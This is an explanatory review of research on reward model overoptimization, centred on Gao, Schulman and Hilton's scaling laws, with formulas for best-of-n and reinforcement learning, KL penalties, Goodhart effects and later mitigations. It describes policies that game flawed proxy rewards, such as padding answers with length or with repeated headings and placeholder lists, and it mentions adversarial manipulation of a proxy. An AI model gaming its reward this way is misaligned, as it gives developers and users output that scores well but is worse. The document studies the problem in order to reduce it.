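# Reward model misgeneralization and overoptimization: Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) and the work that followed

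## How the experiment replaces human judges with a gold reward model

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. They first train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The responses improve at first, but beyond some point their quality falls while the score keeps rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when quality starts to fall and how that point depends on the reward model's size and training data. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges.

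### From human preferences to an optimized policy

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the idea as dividing the problem into learning what the user wants and learning how to achieve it. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages after pretraining, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

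The procedure starts from a language model that already follows instructions, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on human-written examples. The model that produces responses is called the policy, and this starting version is the initial policy. Developers sample two or more responses to the same prompt, and paid labelers say which is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

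The reward model is itself a language model, with a new output layer that produces a single number r for a prompt and a response. For each labeled pair, training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. When both responses score the same, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen response raises the probability to 88% and cuts the loss to 0.13, whereas a lead of 2 for the rejected response costs 2.13. Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

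Developers then optimize the policy against this score. The simplest way is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no further training, but every answer requires n samples. The usual alternative is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes small updates to the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

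Both methods move the policy's distribution of responses away from where it began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

KL(π ‖ π_init) = the average of log π(y) − log π_init(y), over responses y drawn from the optimized policy π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies behave identically, and large when the optimized policy often gives responses that the initial policy would almost never have given. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as an upper bound. Gao and colleagues use the square root of the KL divergence as their distance measure, d. In reinforcement learning, developers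 often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Why the score and the quality come apart

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains why AI developers run into it. People need time and care to judge how helpful or accurate a response is, so developers train a model to predict that judgment and optimize for the predicted judgment instead. This model is called a proxy reward model, and the average score it gives to a policy's responses is the proxy score. Overoptimization means raising the proxy score past the point where true quality begins to fall.

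One candidate cause is misgeneralization, in which the reward model has learned features that track quality only on its training responses and fails on new kinds of response. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. If the longer answer is always the better one in the training data, a reward model can fit the data by rewarding length. Optimization then lengthens answers beyond any in the training data, until the extra words no longer help, but the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the resulting "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's responses.

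The length example is hypothetical, but Gao and colleagues add that in other InstructGPT experiments they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues found a related bias in a reward model for summaries when they had people edit summaries to improve them. Where the edit made the summary shorter, human judges preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), the initial policy's responses averaged 278 characters. Using a reward model that had learned from that policy's responses to choose the best of 16 raised the average to 570. The crowdworkers in that study also liked longer answers, so not all of this growth was error.

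### Why human labels were too costly

Stiennon and colleagues had already found this rise and fall with human judges. They used PPO to train a range of policies to summarize Reddit posts, all against one reward model but with KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, the labelers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is good evidence that overoptimization is not an artifact of simulated judges. But it is a single curve for an early reward model on one task, so it doesn't show how the turning point moves as the reward model gets larger.

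Measuring overoptimization takes many curves with many points on each. Every point is an estimate of how often people prefer one policy's responses, and Gao and colleagues note that the differences to detect are small, so each estimate needs many labels. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to evaluate one model on 805 instructions, and the resulting preference rate had a standard error of almost two percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about twelve times as many comparisons, or about $3,000 for each point on each curve. Training the reward models requires additional labels, and Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours for a single training set.

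### The recipe

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human judges by defining true quality as the output of a fixed model, the gold reward model. They used the 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. Its scores therefore have some of the complexity of real preferences over a broad range of instructions, and it can score as many responses as an experiment requires.

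The policies are GPT-3 models with 1.2B and 6B parameters, fine-tuned on the human-written demonstrations from InstructGPT. The main experiments keep the policy at 1.2B so that differences between curves come from the reward model. Other experiments use the 6B policy to test whether a larger policy exploits the same proxy more.

To make the training data, the authors sampled pairs of responses to the same prompt from the policy, scored both with the gold model and always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They had also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's probabilities, but this gave noisier results. Because the fixed rule gives the same label whether the gold scores are nearly tied or far apart, the proxy cannot learn how confident the gold model was. To correct for this, the authors later rescaled the proxies' scores using labels that contained the gold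 model's probabilities.

They generated 100,000 comparisons in this way and held out 10% to measure how well a proxy predicts the gold model's choices on new responses similar to those it was trained on. Without this check, a fall in quality after optimization could simply mean that the proxy had never learned much.

They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000 comparisons, so that the experiment could measure the effect of size. They left out two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance. Every proxy is smaller than the gold model, which is deliberate in designs of this type. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) explains that the size difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for any finite network to capture.

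Gao and colleagues then optimize against the proxy alone and use the gold model only to measure the outcome. The gold model's average score for the policy's responses, called the gold score, replaces the human ratings used in the summarization study. They plot the proxy and gold scores against the distance d and fit formulas to the gold curve.

The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and raw scores from different models can't be compared directly. To make the curves comparable, the authors shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A positive gold score therefore means that the gold model rates a response above the initial policy's average. The authors made these adjustments after the experiments. Making them beforehand would not have changed which response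 best-of-n picks, and the authors expect it would have had little or no effect on reinforcement learning.

### What the gold model cannot stand in for

The gold score comes from a model, so it can differ from human judgment. In one of the paper's samples, a 1.2B policy answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a 12M proxy picks the best of n answers. At n = 10 it picks "A sponge", which gets a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 it picks a sentence describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability, which gets a higher gold score of 0.55, although most people would prefer "A sponge".

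Gao and colleagues call this setup the main limitation of their work. It captures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it learns from, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want, which can also cause overoptimization. They give the example of a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. InstructGPT had a milder form of the problem, since its labelers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users meant. The gold model's scores are also least reliable at large distances, where the curves turn down, because most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT's reward models came from policies that had only had supervised training, and heavily optimized responses differ from that data.

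Gao and colleagues also warn that their results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3 models, and if they share an error, the policy can exploit it without lowering the gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues later tested how strong such correlations can be. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, made five reward models from each, and used one reward model at a time to pick the best of n responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run rated those picks clearly higher than reward models from other runs did, although all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Even reward models from different runs shared some errors. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the proxies differ in size from the gold model, so they come from separate pretraining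 runs and avoid the worst case, a shared run. Some shared error is still likely, and it would make overoptimization look milder than it is.

Later studies differ in whether the gold model and the proxies come from the same model family. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70B Llama gold model with Qwen3 proxies, and ran the experiment with both noiseless and noisy labels. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the 32B gold model and the proxies are all Qwen3 models, and the follow-up check used another Qwen3 model instead of human judges.

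Real labelers are also inconsistent. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, whereas the gold model's labels are always consistent. This difference may greatly affect overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues compared preferences from three sources: crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and a single GPT-4 prompt. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, response quality rose and then fell as optimization increased. With the GPT-4 prompt, by far the most consistent source, quality did not fall over the range they tested. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so increase overoptimization.

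Inconsistent labels cannot be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues found that the gold score fell even with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies were much smaller than the 7B reward models in *AlpacaFarm*, which may explain the difference. But if Dubois and colleagues are right, curves from consistent labels overestimate how far developers can optimize against a reward model trained on human judgments.

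All of the published curves come from the InstructGPT setting, and Gao and colleagues write that confirming them in other settings would be extremely valuable. In a footnote, they report "visually similar results" in the environment of Nakano, Hilton and colleagues' *WebGPT* (2021), where a GPT-3 model answers long-form questions by searching the web. This adds little independent support, because they give no curves or numbers and WebGPT is also an OpenAI system built on GPT-3.

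## Optimizing against the proxy with best-of-n, reinforcement learning and a KL penalty

The shape of the gold score's rise and fall depends on the optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits each:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, so the initial policy has d = 0 and R = 0. The fitted constants α and β differ between methods and between proxies. α describes how much the gold score initially rises per unit of distance, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. If β were zero, the gold score would rise in proportion to d. Larger proxies have a smaller β.

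### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and the gold score there is α²/4β. (α/2β is the distance at which the maximum falls, although a figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

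With illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples per prompt. The score is back to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples. Under reinforcement learning, with illustrative coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

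The reinforcement learning peak is also far more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. Halving β doubles the peak distance for best-of-n, but in the reinforcement learning example it moves the peak from 7.4 nats to about 400. A small error in the fitted β can therefore cause a large error in the predicted peak.

### From the number of samples to KL divergence

For best-of-n, the formula for KL divergence comes from a short calculation. Rank the initial policy's possible responses by proxy score, and let u be the share that score below a given response. That response wins only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its original probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

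KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n makes the best response the policy can produce n times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed log n. The second term, (n − 1)/n, is subtracted because the selected response is usually not the best possible one, and it approaches 1 as n grows. Each doubling of n adds only about 0.7 nats, so large divergences require many samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) stops at 5 nats, which takes 405 samples per prompt, while 10 nats would take about 60,000.

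The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same. If the policy always gave one answer, the divergence would be zero for any n, and the formula would overestimate it. The formula is therefore an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator that accounts for how likely the chosen response was before selection. For long responses, which rarely repeat, the gap between the formula and the true divergence should be small.

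### How well the formulas hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had chosen its form after trying several on the full data.

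That formula also cannot be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the problem, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that this version extrapolated much worse. A power law, d(α − βd^γ), also has a finite slope but needs a third constant. The best fits had a small γ, which makes the power law nearly the same as the logarithmic form. The logarithmic form is best treated as a convenient description of the middle and far parts of the curve.

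Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It seems to grow roughly in proportion to d at large distances, but a straight line fits poorly, and the fits they tried underestimated the proxy score when extended to larger distances. This matters because developers usually see only the proxy score during training. Estimating α and β requires gold scores, so developers cannot use the laws to locate the gold score's peak from the proxy score alone.

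The curves are also averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look quite different. The series below shows all the best-of-n picks for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Answer picked by the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
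| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

As more answers are sampled, the best proxy score never falls, because a new answer replaces the old one only if it scores higher. The gold score jumps up or down with each replacement, because it depends on the single answer selected. Averaging over prompts smooths out these jumps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also reduce the noise within each prompt by drawing one large sample and weighting every answer by its chance of having the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n.

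### What KL divergence can and cannot measure

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold reward and to overoptimize past it. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its proxy rank, so all of the divergence goes into raising the proxy score. PPO isn't guaranteed to use divergence this way, and without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

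A policy can also change without getting better or worse. If it switched from American to British spelling, the KL divergence would rise while the proxy and gold scores might stay the same. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. It works well within one method; their 1.2B and 6B policies reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

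Plotting the gold score against the proxy score makes the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it then peaks higher than best-of-n. The proxy score is a natural basis for comparison because both methods optimize it, but only when they use the same proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* compared three reward models in its best-of-n test, and the gold model gave the lowest scores to the responses selected by the reward model that had given its own selections the highest scores.

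### Best-of-n at very large n

Theory gives a reason to expect trouble at large n even from a proxy that is accurate on ordinary responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, and n not too small, the shortfall is at most on the order of

C·log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

Here ε is the proxy's typical (root-mean-square) error on the initial policy's responses, and C is larger when the comparison policy favors responses that the initial policy rarely gives. The first term shrinks with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a rare response up to n times as likely, including one that the proxy badly overrates, so the best n is finite. The authors also prove that in some cases the loss does grow as fast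 as the second term.

Those are worst cases, and the measured decline is much gentler. The harmful term in the best-of-n law is βd², which grows only with the logarithm of n. From 1,000 to 60,000 samples, it grows by a factor of 1.7, while ε√n grows by a factor of 7.7.

Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on tasks with known answers, which need no gold model. On grade-school math problems, they used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the initial policy, and the largest raised it by 13.1%. So a large n is not harmful in itself, at least with a good enough reward model. Their alternative algorithm limits how much more likely any response can become, and its guarantee does not worsen as n grows. With the smallest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain,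 which is within the margin of error. With the strongest, it did no better than plain best-of-n.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier theoretical result, which suggested that best-of-n was inferior even with the ideal n, depends on how one measures success. They replace the average true reward with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response beats one from the initial policy. They also measure the proxy's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly, which is closer to how reward models are trained. On these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

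Best-of-n still does harm when n is too large. One remedy is to pick at random from a fixed top fraction of the responses instead of taking the top one. With 10,000 samples and a fraction of 1%, the pick comes from the best 100. Drawing more samples then locates the top 1% more precisely without pushing the choice further into the extreme tail. The developer still has to choose the fraction, and so still needs to know how hard to optimize.

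### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues tested KL penalties of several strengths with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score at that divergence unchanged. Runs with a stronger penalty settled earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments because it only widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

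Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm, which they mostly left at their defaults. PPO also has an implicit penalty that discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy. They found that this penalty seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit one, and they do not know why.

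If the result held generally, a penalty would be just one way of choosing a stopping point. A hard limit on KL would be another, and Aouad and colleagues ask how such a limit should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. But newer experiments suggest that a penalty can also change the gold curve. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8B reward model as the gold model. They kept the KL penalty but periodically reset its reference policy to the current policy. For a 1B model, this gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence than any fixed-reference penalty they tried. The share of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Two of the other three models also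 improved, but the fourth, which started with the highest win rate, did not.

Resetting the reference policy loosens the KL penalty, but no weaker penalty worked as well as the resets, even though the two approaches lead to the same optimal policy in theory. The paper attributes the difference to the path the policy takes during training. Late in each round between resets, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its weights had little effect on the reward. In that region, the proxy and gold models agreed more closely about which responses were better.

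The same authors' second experiment conflicts more directly with the early-stopping result. It used the AlpacaFarm instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the preferences and the final judgments, and every run could stop early. A fixed KL penalty still beat no penalty at all three model sizes, for example by 52.8% to 44.2% for the 3B model. Resets did not consistently improve on the fixed penalty. Penalizing steep reward gradients directly, with no KL penalty, worked best and reached 59.2% for the 3B model. These results may conflict with those of Gao and colleagues because this training method made only one update per batch, so it lacked PPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves and benefited more from an explicit penalty.

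A KL penalty can also stay small when training removes a useful behavior. Suppose the reference policy solves half of its problems by one method and half by another, and training makes it drop the second. The KL divergence is then only log 2, or 0.7 nats, however useful the lost method was. The usual penalty is averaged over the optimized policy's own outputs, so it rises little when the policy stops producing some kinds of output. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found signs of this when they trained a 7B model on math problems. They continued training from the model's best point with penalties of different strengths. Weak and moderate penalties only delayed the decline in validation accuracy, while a very strong one prevented it but also stopped further improvement.

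Their remedy adds a correct answer from the reference policy to each group of training responses and changes the training objective to match. This raised accuracy on a competition math test from 37.1% to 43.0%, and periodically resetting the reference also helped. Because the rewards came from checking answers, performance declined because the policy failed to generalize to new problems, not because it exploited a flawed reward model. The experiment supports the general point about KL penalties but does not test Gao and colleagues' finding.

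### The same pattern with rubric rewards

Many developers now replace the learned reward model with a language model that grades responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall in this setting. They trained an 8B Qwen3 model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge. Every 20 steps, the proxy judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 health questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

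The gold judge is a language model, and nearly every setting had only one run. But a judge that was merely stricter by a constant amount could not make one curve rise while the other fell. Late in training, the responses had also become largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Because the curves track training steps rather than KL divergence, they confirm the pattern but do not test the formula.

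They reduced the decline by hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single way of gaming it was rewarded every time. With about half of the criteria hidden, the average gold score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. The peak scores were only slightly higher, so most of the gain came from a slower decline.

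## Testing whether misgeneralization causes the fall in quality

The gold score's rise and fall does not by itself identify the cause. Gao and colleagues show that ordinary noise in the proxy makes optimization less effective but cannot make it harmful. By elimination, they expect misgeneralization to explain most of what noise does not, though they did not test this directly.

### What noise can and cannot explain

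Suppose a response's proxy score is its gold score plus an independent random error. A response with a very high proxy score then probably has both a high gold score and a positive error. Choosing responses with high proxy scores selects partly for that error, so the gold score rises less than the proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant, who classified the ways Goodhart's law operates, call this regressional Goodhart.

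If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold score at a proxy score of c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression of gold score on proxy score. Its numerator is the covariance of X and X + Z, which equals Var(X) because the error is independent, and its denominator is the variance of X + Z. With a gold variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the slope is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A proxy gain of 3 then brings a gold gain of 2, and the remaining 1 comes from the error. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds.

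The slope is always positive, so no amount of such noise can turn the gold gain into a loss. An error variance of 1 would cut the gain to 1.5, and an error variance of 9 would cut it to 0.3. Since the measured gold score does fall, either the errors violate the assumptions or something other than noise causes the fall.

The assumptions matter because rare, large errors can make quality fall even when they are independent of it. Suppose gold scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy's error is 0 for 99% of responses and 10 for the other 1%. A response with a proxy score of 3 almost certainly has a gold score of 3, but one with a proxy score of 10 almost certainly has the large error and a gold score near 0.

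### The case for extremal Goodhart

Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause. Optimization moves the policy's responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained, where the link between proxy and gold scores is weaker, as with the reward model that keeps rewarding length. Because the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to the distance d, they interpret the difference between its slope and α, one of the two constants in their scaling laws, as the effect of regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β, the constant in the term that bends the gold-score curve downward, to extremal Goodhart.

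The claim that misgeneralization causes the fall in quality is an inference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured each proxy's loss on held-out pairs, but those pairs came from the same source as the training data. On optimized responses, they compared only average scores. A widening gap between the averages means that the proxy overrates those responses, but selecting responses that the proxy happens to score too high also widens the gap. A more direct test would check how well the proxy still ranks responses drawn from the optimized policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes accuracy on the policy's own responses from accuracy on other models' responses, and warns that the latter can mislead when those responses differ substantially from the policy's.

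In an online discussion of the paper, one reader saw no reason why Goodhart effects should separate so neatly into the terms of a formula. Gao replied that the part consisting of a gold score plus well-behaved noise does separate cleanly, but agreed that the rest is less clear. This matters because β includes every effect that bends the curve.

Even the α term may reflect more than one cause. Longer answers might be better in the training data only because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing a proxy that rewards length would then produce longer answers with no more information. Gao and colleagues call this causal Goodhart and note that in their experiment it would look much like regressional Goodhart. They do not expect adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy manipulates the proxy, because their models were too weak for it, but they warn that the scaling laws may break down for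 models capable of it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed reward errors, for which the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. They proved that, with such errors, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy in KL divergence and gaining essentially no true utility.

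The proof works by making responses with extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so that one response in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the original policy. If it instead gives responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by at least as much and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−x), either change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

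A KL penalty therefore does not rule out such policies. But the theorem shows only that they exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence than to find them.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into this paper, uses a simpler model of optimization that keeps only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and has a heavy enough tail, true value rises at first and then sinks back to its starting level as the threshold increases. This resembles the early part of an overoptimization curve. But true value cannot sink below its starting level, because with independent error, better responses are always more likely to pass the threshold. The fitted scaling laws do fall below zero at large distances, although this is weak evidence because it comes from extrapolating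 a formula.

Light-tailed, independent errors are much less dangerous. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's initial probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Since the reward is utility plus error, this factor is the product of a utility term and an error term. If utility and error are independent, the utility term raises average utility regardless of the error term. Kwa and colleagues prove that average utility then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility has no upper bound.

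Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4B-parameter model and the 7B-parameter Starling. The rewards for random strings of tokens and for text written by a Llama chat model looked mostly light-tailed, though Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 1.9 above the Llama model's average and was extremely improbable. Using it for 1% of responses would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain a fall in quality with these two models, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might differ.

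Their preferred explanation for Gao and colleagues' result is that the proxy's error and utility are not independent. The responses that the proxy overrates most may have features that make them worse. This is close to extremal Goodhart, but dependent errors can also lower utility without any new kinds of response. In one of their examples, utility is normally distributed with variance 1. The proxy is exact except for responses with utility between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of utility. Keeping responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average utility of 0.74. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to 0.32, because nearly all the responses that pass are mediocre and have large positive errors.

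A best-of-n curve could therefore turn down because of errors that were already present in the initial policy's responses. A commenter on the blog post raised a related objection, that it is implausible for the error to be independent of utility because proxies typically fail by behaving differently in unfamiliar situations. Replying to a different reader, one author wrote that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall, but that they had wanted to show that even an error independent of utility can lead to bad outcomes.

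### Tracking accuracy as the policy moves

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, come closer to a direct test. They first explain why a reward model can stay wrong about later policies' responses even with unlimited data. Training finds the parameters that best predict preferences between the initial policy's responses. If no parameters match human preferences for all responses, the best compromise depends on which responses are common. As the policy changes, other responses become common, and different parameters would fit them better.

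Suppose the reward model in the answer-length example can represent only a straight line. A line fitted to answers of 50 to 150 words can be correct over that range and still be wrong for much longer answers. Training on a million more answers of the same lengths would not correct it.

The argument depends on the reward model's limited capacity. With unlimited data, a reward model that could represent the true preferences exactly could fit them without compromise. Limited data is a separate obstacle. In a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues, the number of comparisons limits the achievable gain however far the policy moves, but this limit makes the gold score level off rather than fall.

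Ackermann and colleagues illustrate their argument with a toy task in which a response is a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface over it. The initial policy samples points around the center. The reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, too small to capture the whole surface. They draw pairs of points from the current policy and measure how often the learned and true rewards rank them the same way. This accuracy is high for the initial policy but drops quickly as PPO moves the policy away from its starting point, while the true reward rises and then falls.

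They then refit the reward model to the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The weight of a pair is the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the initial one. The refitted model is more accurate near the current policy, and after three rounds of training the policy is close to optimal. This required no new labels, so the original data contained useful information that the first fit had not used.

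This is the clearest demonstration of the proposed mechanism, but the setting was designed to produce it. The recovery in ranking accuracy after reweighting is more informative than the drop, because accuracy can also fall without misgeneralization. When a policy's responses become more alike, their true scores move closer together, and a proxy with unchanged noise will rank more pairs wrongly.

Ackermann and colleagues trained language model policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8B reward model as the gold model. They refitted the proxy between rounds and changed the reference policy in the KL penalty from the initial policy to the policy at the start of each round. Across three random seeds, a 1B policy's win rate against the reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard PPO to 73.6% with the full method. When GPT-4.1 Nano provided the labels and the final judgments, the win rate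 rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

To find out which change was responsible, they tested parts of the method separately, with one seed each:

| Training method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with a reset of the value function and optimizer | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with a new KL reference, same reward model | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% | −7.56 |
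| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Changing only the KL reference, with the same reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The reweighted reward model adds at most 4.2 points, which is not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment, where the standard deviation was 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the full method.

The reweighting was also very mild. Importance weights can vary enormously between pairs, so they were flattened by raising each to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the current policy then counts only about 1.4% more. Powers up to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. No run refitted the reward model with equal weights, so some of the remaining gain might come from simply training another reward model with different random errors.

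Changing the reference effectively weakens the KL penalty, so the paper also tests standard PPO with different penalty strengths. The best setting improved PPO's gold score, but the full method still had a higher best gold score and a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. This agrees with the later experiments on resetting the reference policy. The summarization results are therefore good evidence for moving the KL reference, but only weak evidence that correcting the reward model for the policy's shift removes the cause of overoptimization.

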